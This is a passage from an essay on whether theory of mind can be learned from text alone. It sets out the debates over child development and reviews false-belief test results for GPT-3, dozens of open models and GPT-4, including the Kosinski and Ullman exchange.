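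Some evidence of an early ability survives. Several studies gave toddlers a chance to help an adult who was trying to get at a toy, and found that the children behaved differently depending on whether the adult had seen the toy move. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues note that the children could do this by distinguishing people who know from people who don't, without any idea of what a mistaken person believes. Powell and colleagues consider the same possibility for their 18-month-olds. Infants may well bring something to understanding people, but the argument from timing has lost most of its best evidence, because the research no longer supports a confident claim that infants represent false beliefs before they can talk.

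### Mindreading as something taught

If infants do not have the concept of belief, children must get it from somewhere. *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (Heyes and Frith, 2014) compares mindreading to literacy. Mindreaders recover meaning from faces and actions, much as readers do from marks on a page. Both skills depend on dedicated brain areas, can be impaired by heritable disorders, and vary between cultures around a common core. Reading is only a few thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a brain area for it, so a specialized brain area does not prove that a skill is innate.

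Heyes and Frith suggest that infants have mechanisms that produce accurate expectations about behaviour, and that explicit mindreading is a separate skill that each generation teaches the next through verbal instruction. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes places this skill, along with imitation and language, among the distinctively human mechanisms that cultural rather than genetic evolution has shaped.

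Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, reject the analogy between the two. They observe that the analogy requires mindreading to vary as much across cultures as reading words does, which is a demanding condition. *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, finds that a purely evolutionary account cannot easily explain why mindreading differs between cultures and why people are so often wrong about each other, while the cultural account has the opposite problem.

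The cultural account is the more encouraging one for language models. If parents use words to teach children about minds, then novels, advice columns and letters contain much of the same material. The Nicaraguan signers who still failed false-belief tests as adults also fit this account well. But parents teach in conversation with a particular child, about people and objects they can both see, and text preserves only the words.

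### The objection aimed at machines

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this objection in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between the form of an expression and something outside language that the speaker wants to communicate. Form is only one side of this relation, and they argue that a model trained on form alone has no way to learn the other.

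In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies so well that it cuts in and poses as one of the correspondents. It manages small talk. Then a bear attacks the other correspondent, who asks for help making a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear, and it cannot work out what would help just from knowing which words follow which.

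The objection is weaker than it may seem for the passage about John and the book, because the text states everything a reader needs for the answer: where the book was, who moved it and who had left the room. A learner could pick up from thousands of stories that people who leave a room miss what happens there, whether or not its word "room" refers to anything. It is more likely to fail when the answer depends on a physical fact that the passage leaves out. If John waits in the doorway while Mary slides the book behind an armchair, whether he knows where it is depends on his angle of view. People work this out by picturing the scene, using years of experience with furniture and doorways.

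In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), Sap and colleagues raised a different problem, that writers leave out what they expect readers to infer. A novelist might write "Tom came home and went straight to the drawer. 'Who's been in here?' he shouted" without stating the belief that explains both sentences, that his letter was in the drawer. The more ordinary an inference about someone's mind, the less reason anyone has to write it down, so a text-only learner may have the least evidence about the inferences people make most easily. Sap and colleagues also tested models with questions about everyday social situations, and Hu and colleagues summarize the models' performance as poor. The argument about omission is now more relevant than those scores, because the models date from 2022 or earlier.

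Text can still contain evidence of a belief that the writer leaves out. Tom's shout is hard to predict for a reader who thinks he expected an empty drawer, so tracking what he believed still helps a model somewhat in predicting the text. But the model has to infer the belief from its effects, much as a child has to infer it from behaviour, and it loses one advantage of learning from text, which is that writers can state what people think.

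### What scale adds

Defenders of text reply that modern models are trained on so much text that even rare evidence becomes plentiful. Yang and colleagues cite three estimates of how many words a child hears by age five, from Hart and Risley (1992), Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) and Frank (2023). One such model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, was pre-trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 4.7 trillion words.

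| Estimate of a child's input | Words by age five | Olmo 3's input is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and Risley | 15–55 million | 86,000–310,000 |
| Gilkerson and colleagues | 10–35 million | 130,000–470,000 |
| Frank | 6–60 million | 79,000–790,000 |

The model therefore gets roughly 80,000 to 800,000 times as many words as a five-year-old. A child who heard 30 million words every five years would need almost 800,000 years to catch up. The conversion from tokens to words is rough, especially because some of the training data is computer code, but even with a large error the model would still get tens of thousands of times as many words as the child.

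Suppose that people spell out some connection, such as "he hadn't seen her move it, so he thought it was still there", only once in every ten million words. A child who has heard 30 million words will have heard three examples, while Olmo 3's training text will contain about 470,000, involving different people, objects and reasons for not seeing. A learner with three examples could easily mistake a coincidence for a rule, but one with several hundred thousand can check which features of the story matter. Scale also answers part of the argument about omission, because a few people, such as authors of children's books, witnesses in court and forum users who misunderstood a joke, will explain what most writers leave out.

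Text can be poor in quality as well as quantity. *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024) separates the two, with quality covering things like a consistent variety of words and structures. Text does well on both for topics that people write about, but it may do badly on quality for questions they usually answer by looking.

### Two claims that a model's success could support

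Suppose that a base model learned from trillions of tokens to follow what characters believe. (About a third of the open models that Trott and colleagues tested do show some sensitivity to what a character knows.) It would be tempting to conclude that children need no innate concept of belief either. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- Belief reasoning is learnable from some body of text by a learner with no innate social concepts.
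- A child could learn belief reasoning, without innate social concepts, from the input that a child actually gets.

The model's success would support the first claim but barely affect the second, because Chomsky's argument was always about learning from a poor stimulus. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) contrasts people, who acquire language despite a poor stimulus, with models, which learn because of a rich one.

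The first claim still matters because it would count against the idea that beliefs are too abstract to learn about from experience. A learner that started without the concept of belief would have acquired at least the pattern of predictions that goes with it. Scholl and Leslie could reply that the model had help, because the people who wrote its training text already had a theory of mind and had sorted the behaviour they described into believing, wanting and pretending. That is fair, but children also grow up among people who talk in these terms, and on Heyes and Frith's account this is how they acquire the skill.

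A language model can lack innate social concepts and still have other things built in. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) cites Marco Baroni's point that the mathematical structure of a neural network favours some generalizations over others. The random numbers with which training begins may also help, because the more parameters a model has, the better the chance that some of them start in a useful arrangement. Neither of these is a concept of belief, but they mean that a model's success would not show that a blank slate can learn about minds.

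To test the second claim, researchers would have to train models on as many words as a child hears and then give them the false-belief passages. Success would be strong evidence, because the model would have less information than a child, who can also see and ask questions. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the child's extra information might come from genes or from living among people. Linguists have already run this kind of test on grammar.

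### The precedent in syntax

The BabyLM Challenge, held in 2023, 2024 and 2025, invites researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, the amount a person might encounter while growing up. Yang and colleagues built their largest training set from the text of the 2025 round. They also built smaller sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, to match estimates of what children hear before age five.

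They tested four patterns that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar. For each, a model was given hundreds of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and scored a point whenever it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing gives 50%. They removed every sentence that would directly reveal the right rule from the smaller sets, leaving only indirect evidence. The table gives the accuracy of their transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model of the same design trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly eight billion words.

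| Pattern | Grammatical and ungrammatical example | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | "Can the girl who is singing swim?" / "Is the girl who singing can swim?" | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of) | "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" / "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
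| Binding (what "herself" can refer to) | "The boy said the girl likes herself" / "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | "When do you wanna laugh?" / "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

Even when trained on 10 million words with no direct evidence, the models did better than chance on all four patterns. Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to these generalizations. If the same holds for theory of mind, removing every "thinks that" from a training set might do less damage than expected, because models could learn the same thing from other kinds of sentences.

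The scores are modest, though, and a program with almost no grammar can score above chance. Yang and colleagues also tested a program that only counts sequences of up to five words. With 10 million words, it scored 60.7% on question formation, higher than the transformer. But it did worse than guessing on binding, so the transformers had learned something more on at least that pattern.

The models also needed more words than children do. On question formation, the transformers were still at chance after 100 million words, while children master it after perhaps a third as many. Yang and colleagues caution that experiments with children use different methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable. They tried to close the gap by building in biases, such as practice with nested brackets before any English, closer attention to phrase structure, and a short memory that lengthened during training.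 These biases improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four patterns.

Linguists disagree about what to make of results like these. Steven Piantadosi's *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) argues that models succeed even though their design puts few constraints on what they can learn, so children need no innate grammar. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) replies that people don't learn from so much data, and that the poverty argument rests entirely on the gap between a child's small input and large ability. The reply seems right on this point, because Piantadosi's examples came from models trained on vastly more text than a child receives. Those examples support a claim about what text can teach in principle.

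In a 2024 paper in *Linguistic Inquiry*, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir argued that if a model fails to learn some piece of grammar despite having far more text than a child, the text probably does not contain enough evidence for a learner of that type, and children must bring something else. They tested models on exceptions to the island rule. English speakers accept "Which report did you file without reading?" because the gap after "file" makes the otherwise forbidden gap after "reading" acceptable. Without that first gap, as in "Which report did you leave without reading?", the question sounds wrong to many of them. According to Yang and colleagues, the models recognized islands but showed no sensitivity to such exceptions.

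A failure of this kind may reflect the limits of the particular models as well as those of the text. A larger network might find the pattern in the same data, and anyone arguing that the text is too poor would then have to point to rarer sentences. Success is also inconclusive, since a model might do well by using a shortcut. Syntax offers a precedent for both sides of the debate about theory of mind, because general-purpose learners trained on about as many words as a child hears did better than many nativists expected but still fell well short of children.

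To imitate the simple written material that children meet, for example when adults read to them, Yang and colleagues included short stories written by AI in each of their child-sized training sets, with 22 million words of them in the largest. These stories would matter more for theory of mind than they do for grammar. A model that learned about beliefs from them would be learning partly from another model trained on billions of words. A fair test of what a child's input can teach about minds would have to leave them out.

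### What more text cannot supply

In the table above, GPT-2 does better than the small models on three patterns but much worse on the fourth, "wanna". It scored below chance there even though it was trained on about 80 times as many words as the largest child-sized set. Yang and colleagues suggest that the kind of text is responsible. People say "wanna" all the time but seldom write it, and it appeared in only about one sentence in 9,000 in the Wikipedia articles Yang and colleagues collected. The child-sized sets included children's conversation and film subtitles, where it is more common.

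The examples GPT-2 needed were rare, and a large enough collection of formal prose might eventually have supplied enough of them. Multiplying a text by 100,000 turns three examples into 300,000, but it can't add examples of something the text never records. Some of the cues people use to read each other are almost absent from writing. A listener may learn more from a pause before "fine", a glance at the door, or the difference between a real and a polite laugh than from the sentence itself. Novelists describe such cues when they matter to the plot, mostly in the same few phrases ("she hesitated"). They give their interpretation of the pause, but rarely its length or the sound of the voice.

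Blind children acquire language normally, as Yang and colleagues point out in defence of their text-only models, so children can learn grammar without sight. But blind children also take part in conversations, which a model does not do during pre-training. A girl who tells her brother that his present is in the wardrobe finds out at once that he did not know, and that she has spoiled a surprise. She made a prediction about his mind, acted on it and saw the result. Pre-training text contains many conversations, including some in which somebody makes this mistake, but the model cannot ask a character what he was thinking, or say something different and see how he reacts. Longer transcripts would not change this, because they would only add more of other people's mistakes and corrections. Whether a learner that only observes can discover causes at all is a separate dispute.

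## What open models learn about beliefs from text

In 2022, Trott and colleagues gave all 192 false-belief passages to GPT-3 and one each to 1,156 paid online participants. GPT-3 gave the right place the higher probability in 74.5% of the passages, and participants chose it 82.7% of the time. GPT-3's log odds also shifted with what the character had seen, whether or not the last sentence contained the word "thinks".

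Human accuracy depends on which participants are included. Participants also had to say where the object was at the start and end of the story, and the researchers excluded the 513 who got at least one of these questions wrong, as they had planned. Three quarters of the wrong answers named neither place in the story, so many of these people had probably barely read it. If the researchers had kept everyone who completed the sentence with one of the two places, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Attentive readers are the better comparison for what people can do, but the eight-point gap is less robust than it looks.

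The 74.5% also came from the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The largest base version, trained on text alone, got 60.4% right, and the smallest models did no better than chance.

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) added five other tests to see whether GPT-3's success extended beyond false beliefs. They describe the collection, called EPITOME, in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*.

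| Test | What the reader has to do | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predict where a character will look | 61% | 74% | 83% |
| Recursive mindreading | Follow up to seven nested mental states ("Anne knows that Bob believes that ...") | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| Short story | Explain the feelings of characters in a Hemingway story | not reported | 62% | 46% |
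| Strange stories | Explain why someone said something they did not literally mean | 75% | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | Decide whether a remark is a request, given what the speaker knows | 47% | 50% | 63% |
| "Some" and "all", first version | Decide what "some" implies, given what the speaker has checked | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| "Some" and "all", second version | The same, with numbers as well | 49% | 45% | 73% |

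The tuned model explained white lies and unhappy couples about as well as people did. It did badly when it had to use a speaker's knowledge to interpret a remark. If Jonathan says "it's cold in here", he may be asking someone to turn on the heater, but not if he knows the heater is broken. People took this into account, while GPT-3 treated every remark as a request. In recursive mindreading, it did no better than chance beyond five levels of nested mental states, although it could answer equally nested questions about other things, such as who was whose sister. Larger models did better on false belief but not on indirect requests. The first version of the "some" test is weak evidence, because people also did poorly on it and Jones and colleagues suspect its wording was ambiguous.

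### Forty-one open models

OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-3 used in these studies, and nobody outside the company could inspect its training data. Trott and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the false-belief test on 41 models that anyone can download, 20 of them base models and 21 instruction-tuned. The models come from five families: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and Pythia, an older set from the research group EleutherAI.

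For each model, the researchers tried to predict the log odds from the wording of the last sentence and the order in which the story mentions the two places. They then added whether the character had seen the object move, and checked whether the prediction improved by more than chance would explain. A few of the 41 models would pass this test by luck, so the researchers applied a correction that made the test stricter. Fourteen models (34%) still passed, and the log odds shifted in the right direction in all of them.

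Average accuracy across all 41 models was only 56.4%. The instruction-tuned models averaged 59.4%, which implies about 53% for the base models, barely better than guessing. This comparison is a little unfair to base models because the Pythia models, which did badly, exist only in base versions. The OLMo 2 models with 13 billion parameters, including the base version, had the best score, 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's. One such base model is enough to show that a model can learn sensitivity to beliefs from text. But the low average counts against the claim that any model of this size will learn it if trained on a lot of text.

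Larger models tended to be more accurate, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, although the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did better than the 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers also tested seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, so none beat the best of the smaller models.

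The number of training tokens had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence against the reply that the amount of text answers the poverty argument. Developers often train all the models in a family on similar amounts, so comparing finished models can hardly separate the effect of more text from the other differences between families.

Rivière and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of model size and amount of training text by testing checkpoints saved during training. They compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, whose models saw only 299 billion tokens each. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 saw five trillion tokens, about 17 times as many, and improved. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also improved with more text, but the smallest, with one billion parameters, stayed near chance after four trillion tokens. The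 two families were also trained on different text, so some of OLMo 2's advantage may come from better data. Still, the amount of text does seem to matter, provided that the model is large enough to learn from it.

### Do the models explain people's answers?

A model might be less accurate than people and still capture all the information they use, if the same passages were easy or hard for both. Trott and colleagues therefore also checked whether a model's log odds could "explain away" the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers, but the log odds never fully explained it.

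Suppose that a model gives log odds of zero both for a passage in which John was in the kitchen and for one in which he watched Mary move the book. If people relied only on the statistics the model has learned, they would answer "box" about equally often for both. If 80% of them answer "box" for the first passage and 20% for the second, they must be using something that the log odds do not capture. A regression makes this comparison across all the passages at once:

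tendency to answer "box" = *a* + *b* × (model's log odds) + *c* × (John's knowledge) + effects of wording and order

A *c* of zero would mean that the model's predictions fully explain the effect, but *c* was not zero even for the seven larger models. The best model's log odds alone accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages. Jones and colleagues had likewise found, on all four kinds of test where they could check, that what the characters knew or believed still influenced people's answers after accounting for GPT-3's predictions.

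The test may have failed because people have another source of information, such as an innate mechanism or a life among other people. But it would also fail if people had learned everything from language and the models had learned only part of it, since the part a model had missed would show up in *c*. The log odds measure what a particular model has extracted from its training text, which may be much less than the text contains. Larger models did predict people's answers better, as we would expect if smaller ones had missed something.

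Trott and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that success would also have been ambiguous, because people might use an innate ability to produce the same answers that a model learns to imitate from text.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

The models did learn one human tendency, which is to take "thinks" as a hint that a belief may be false. "Know" is a factive verb, so "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" assumes that Bo went. "Think" is non-factive, so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" leaves open whether Bo went. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that a speaker who was sure Bo had gone would normally choose "knows", so "thinks" hints that Alex may be wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition.

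In the false-belief passages, both people and most of the 41 models followed this hint, even when John had watched the book move. Trott and colleagues found that the hint's effect on people was at the 49th percentile of its effects on the models. What John had seen affected people more than it affected any model.

Trott and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. The word "thinks" is itself associated with error, and a model can learn this from the many sentences in which someone thinks something doubtful or false. To follow what John has seen, a reader has to picture the scene and track each character's place in it, which may be much harder to learn from patterns of words.

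The hint distorts false-belief tests because it pushes models towards the right answer when John is mistaken and the wrong answer when he isn't. Kouwenhoven and colleagues studied this in 17 newer models from six families, including Olmo 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. With "thinks", the models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones; without it, the pattern reversed. The table shows the effect in the four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the first stage of pre-training. Its percentages are converted from the accuracies in the study and show how often each model preferred the place where the character had left the object. A model that always answered correctly would score 100% when the character was absent for the move and 0% when he was present.

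| Parameters | Without "thinks": absent | Without "thinks": present | Difference | With "thinks": absent | With "thinks": present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 2 points | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 4 points | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 44 points | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 58 points | 98% | 65% | 33 points |

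With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gets 94% of the false-belief passages right, but it also answers with the first place 81% of the time when John watched the book move. Most of its success on the false-belief passages therefore comes from a preference for the first place, and testing only those passages would overstate its ability.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The differences in the table suggest a more favourable reading. Without "thinks", larger models distinguish much better between a character who saw the move and one who did not. With it, they also improve, though less steadily. But they also favour the first place more in general, which lowers their scores on true beliefs. People's overall accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a difference of about 65 points. The 32-billion-parameter model comes fairly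 close to this without "thinks" but falls far short with it.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model should be credited with theory of mind only if it does equally well on true and false beliefs. This standard is demanding, since adults also find the true-belief passages somewhat harder. But if a single verb can so easily lead a model to the wrong answer, the model is not relying on the story alone.

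To test whether the verb causes the change, they intervened on the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned OLMo 2. They recorded its internal state at the end of passages with "thinks" and of matching passages without it, and computed the difference between the two, which they call a "think vector". They then added this vector to the model's internal state, or subtracted it, as the model processed a story they had not used to compute it. Adding it to passages without "thinks" made the model more accurate when the character's belief was false and less accurate when it was true, much as the word itself does. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

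Adding the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it was already near its best and the change disrupted it. The vector may also contain more than the meaning of "thinks", since the two endings, "goes to get the book from the" and "thinks the book is in the", differ in other words too. The experiment still shows that something in the ending can change the answer while the story stays the same.

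Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the models have learned a stereotype. Training text probably contains many stories with the same plot as the one about Sally and Anne. They propose to test this suspicion by pre-training a model on text without such stories. If that model still distinguished between a John who saw the move and one who did not, it could not have learned the distinction by copying that plot.

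### When the ability appears in training

Models learn grammar long before they learn to follow beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on BLiMP, a test that covers 67 points of English grammar and meaning. The model scored over 80% within 25 billion tokens of training. On the false-belief passages, it needed at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance, and its scores kept fluctuating after that, while its grammar scores stayed stable.

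Three hundred billion tokens is about 240 billion words, roughly 4,000 times the highest estimate of how many words a child hears by age five. The result is therefore evidence only about what text can teach in principle.

Rivière and colleagues place the change later, near the end of the first stage of pre-training, which lasts about four or five trillion tokens. The two teams chose different checkpoints and scored the completions slightly differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The ability also comes and goes between checkpoints, so it has no clear starting point.

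The late change in the 13-billion-parameter model was abrupt, with accuracy rising on false-belief passages without "thinks" and falling on true-belief passages with it. Both changes would occur if the model simply began to favour the place where the character had left the object, so the rise is not clear evidence of a new ability to follow beliefs. That preference cannot be the whole explanation, because by the end of this stage the model still chose the right place in 90% of the true-belief passages without "thinks". Some of the apparent emergence of theory of mind is probably a change in which answer the model prefers.

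### What the model understands of the scene

A reader who knows that John is wrong about the book should also know where the book is and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested this by replacing the last sentence of each passage with an unfinished sentence about a fact in the story, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" or "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". Completing these requires only a representation of who and what is where in the story, which psychologists call a situation model, and no theory of mind.

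In some ways, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 developed as one would hope. It learned to identify the object's initial and final locations before it became good at the false-belief passages, and it remained better at this. It also learned to identify the character who moved the object. Understanding what happened seems to come before understanding what a character failed to notice, which is the expected order if the second depends on the first.

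But the model could not reliably identify who had put the object in its original place. In the passage about the book, it tended to name Mary instead of John, the character whose beliefs it is supposed to track. The same error appeared when the researchers made the questions as alike as possible, so the wording did not explain it.

The model made a stranger mistake about Mary's own beliefs. She put the book in the basket herself, so "Mary thinks the book is in the" should always end with "basket", but the model tended to predict "box". It was more likely to do so when John had been out of the room, even though his absence shouldn't affect what Mary believes. The word "thinks" caused the same error in only one other model tested, a tiny Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

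A person who made these mistakes would seem not to have understood the story. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to track what characters think. It responds to John's absence, to the word "thinks" and to the places where the object has been, but it does not keep a separate record for each character. A score on the standard passages would not reveal such errors, because those passages include no questions about Mary.

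### What post-training adds

If models learn to track people's beliefs mainly by learning to cooperate with users, text alone explains less of this ability. An earlier study of language models and schoolchildren proposed that tuning a model to be helpful resembles the social pressure on people to take each other's point of view. GPT-3's results fit this idea, because the instruction-tuned version was about 14 points more accurate than the base version.

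Trott and colleagues found that instruction tuning had no significant effect on accuracy among 41 open models, after controlling for model size and the amount of training text. Because completing a sentence might put a tuned assistant at a disadvantage, they also rephrased the passages as questions and answers. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were somewhat more accurate overall. The improvement was mostly on false beliefs in sentences without "thinks", so the tuned models depended less on the verb. Rivière and colleagues saw the same improvement in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but the 32-billion-parameter version became markedly worse on true beliefs after tuning. Under the cooperative explanation, tuning should improve performance on both true and false beliefs, because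 a helpful assistant has to know when a user is right as well as when the user is wrong.

Models trained to reason through a problem before answering became even more dependent on "thinks". The test may be unfair to these models because it measures the probability of the very next word, which leaves no room for the step-by-step reasoning they were trained to do. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they would do if they could first write out what each character had seen.

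Before any post-training, the 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 already distinguished between characters who had seen the move and those who had not. Post-training therefore does not seem to be the source of the ability, at least in OLMo 2, though it changed how well the models did on each kind of passage.

### How much of the training was ordinary text

The base version of OLMo 2 that Trott and colleagues tested had gone through mid-training, so it had learned from more than ordinary text. According to the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the data for this stage came from a collection that includes 17 billion tokens of instruction data and 10.7 billion tokens of mostly synthetic mathematics. *OLMo-Detect* adds that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote some of the mathematics. The base version of Olmo 3 is further from ordinary text in one respect. *Olmo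 3* reports that the model's mid-training data include 1.1 billion tokens from a set of examples made for supervised fine-tuning, in addition to five billion tokens of older instruction data.

Synthetic mathematics is unlikely to teach a model much about passages like the one about John and his book. Instruction data are a more serious concern, because they may include questions about stories. The checkpoints in the table above come from before mid-training, so they avoid this problem. The 32-billion-parameter model was already right in about 73% of the passages, nearly matching the tuned GPT-3 without this material. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found no clear difference between the start and end of mid-training.

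Before mid-training, the 13-billion-parameter model was right in about 64% of the passages. That is roughly ten points below the best score Trott and colleagues report, which they give for both the finished base model and its tuned versions. The gap could come from mid-training after all, or from the two teams' different ways of scoring words. Scoring both checkpoints the same way could settle this. Until then, 64% is the safer estimate of what the model learned from its first-stage text, mostly web pages.

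Web pages may also contain chatbot conversations, or articles that explain the Sally-Anne test and give the answer. The searches for leaked test material covered only the 192 passages themselves, so they would not have found other stories with the same plot. The passages also come from just 12 stories, so a model that had learned this one plot could do well on the whole set.

The largest open models in these studies have about 70 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3, and none of the studies includes the best commercial systems. Trott and colleagues think those systems might well do better, but left them out because companies disclose too little about them, including any hidden instructions and outside tools the systems use. Even if a commercial system scores well, its ability may not be stable, since some have failed when researchers made small changes to the stories.

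## Do high test scores survive changes to the tests?

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University started the argument over commercial systems with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). He reported that models from before 2020 solved almost none of his 40 false-belief tasks, while a version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-old children. Critics soon found that small changes to the stories could make a model fail. Kosinski then rewrote the tasks and added controls for the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024.

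### Kosinski's tasks and scores

Half of the tasks follow the Sally-Anne plot, and the other half involve a mislabelled container. In one of the latter, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model completes one sentence about what is in the bag (the right word is "popcorn") and another in which Sam tells a friend what she has found (the right word is "chocolate").

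A model could get a false-belief story right by assuming that characters are always mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three versions in which Sam's belief is true because she looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her about the popcorn and she believes it. He also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories. This made eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model solved the task only if it completed all 16 correctly.

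| Model | Tasks solved, first version | Tasks solved, revised version with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, January 2022 | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 95% | 75% |

The strict scoring makes the differences between models look larger than they are. If a model's errors were independent, it would solve about 5% of the tasks if it got 83% of the sentences right, 19% if it got 90% right, and 72% if it got 98% right. GPT-4 may therefore have been only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 on each sentence. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which matches the average for six-year-olds in earlier studies, but Kosinski notes that those studies usually scored children less strictly.

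He suggests that the ability emerged as a by-product of learning language, since tracking beliefs helps a model predict text. He also infers that a single ability lies behind both types of task, because scores on the two rose together across the 11 models, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation is weak evidence for a single ability, because the models range from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tests would rise together over that range.

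### Ullman's alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman changed two of Kosinski's original stories and gave them to GPT-3.5, the best model in the first version of Kosinski's study. In one, the bag of popcorn is made of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". Sam finds it and reads the label, which still says "chocolate". She can see the popcorn, so the label should not mislead her. But GPT-3.5 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" 95% of the time and with "popcorn" 0% of the time.

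This answer suggests that the model had learned that characters in such stories usually believe the label when it differs from the contents. A model can use that rule to answer the original story correctly without considering what Sam can see.

Ullman made eight alterations. The last four change a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. After each story, GPT-3.5 completed one sentence containing "believes" or "thinks" and another containing neither verb, such as "John will look for the cat in the". The table shows how often it gave the answer that fits the original story but not the altered one.

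| Alteration | With "believes" or "thinks" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
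| The sentence is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 did worse on the sentence with "believes" or "thinks" in all eight cases. With the transparent bag, it got the other sentence right, most often completing "She loves eating" with "popcorn", but an accidental double space before one sentence made "chocolate" the more likely ending. The poorer results with "believes" and "thinks" resemble the effect of "thinks" on open models, so some of the errors may come from the verb as well as the familiar plot, although the paired sentences also differ in other ways.

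The stories about the cat are less convincing than those about the bag because they keep a sentence from the original saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. A reader could take this to mean that he doesn't know where the cat is. The story in which Sam wrote the bag's label herself has no similar sentence to suggest that the label would fool her.

Ullman thinks that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized the easy answers. This is a strong argument against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general method for working out beliefs, but a weaker one against the claim that the model usually answers ordinary stories as people do.

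### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski answered that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures do not show how often a model fails. This is a fair objection, since Ullman did not report every case he tried. But Kosinski's own controls later measured the failure rate and showed that Ullman was right about the model he had tested. GPT-3.5 solved 60% of the rewritten tasks without the true-belief stories and 20% with them.

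GPT-4 did much better, correctly completing the sentence about Sam's belief 99.6% of the time when her cousin told her about the popcorn. The story is worded differently from Ullman's version with a trusted friend, but it tests the same thing, so this failure seems specific to older models. The controls did not include a transparent container.

Kosinski also argued that GPT-3.5 might have failed with the transparent bag because it did not understand transparency, in which case the failure would be weak evidence about theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this kind of explanation by changing the story in small steps. They concluded that models often fail because they do not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it.

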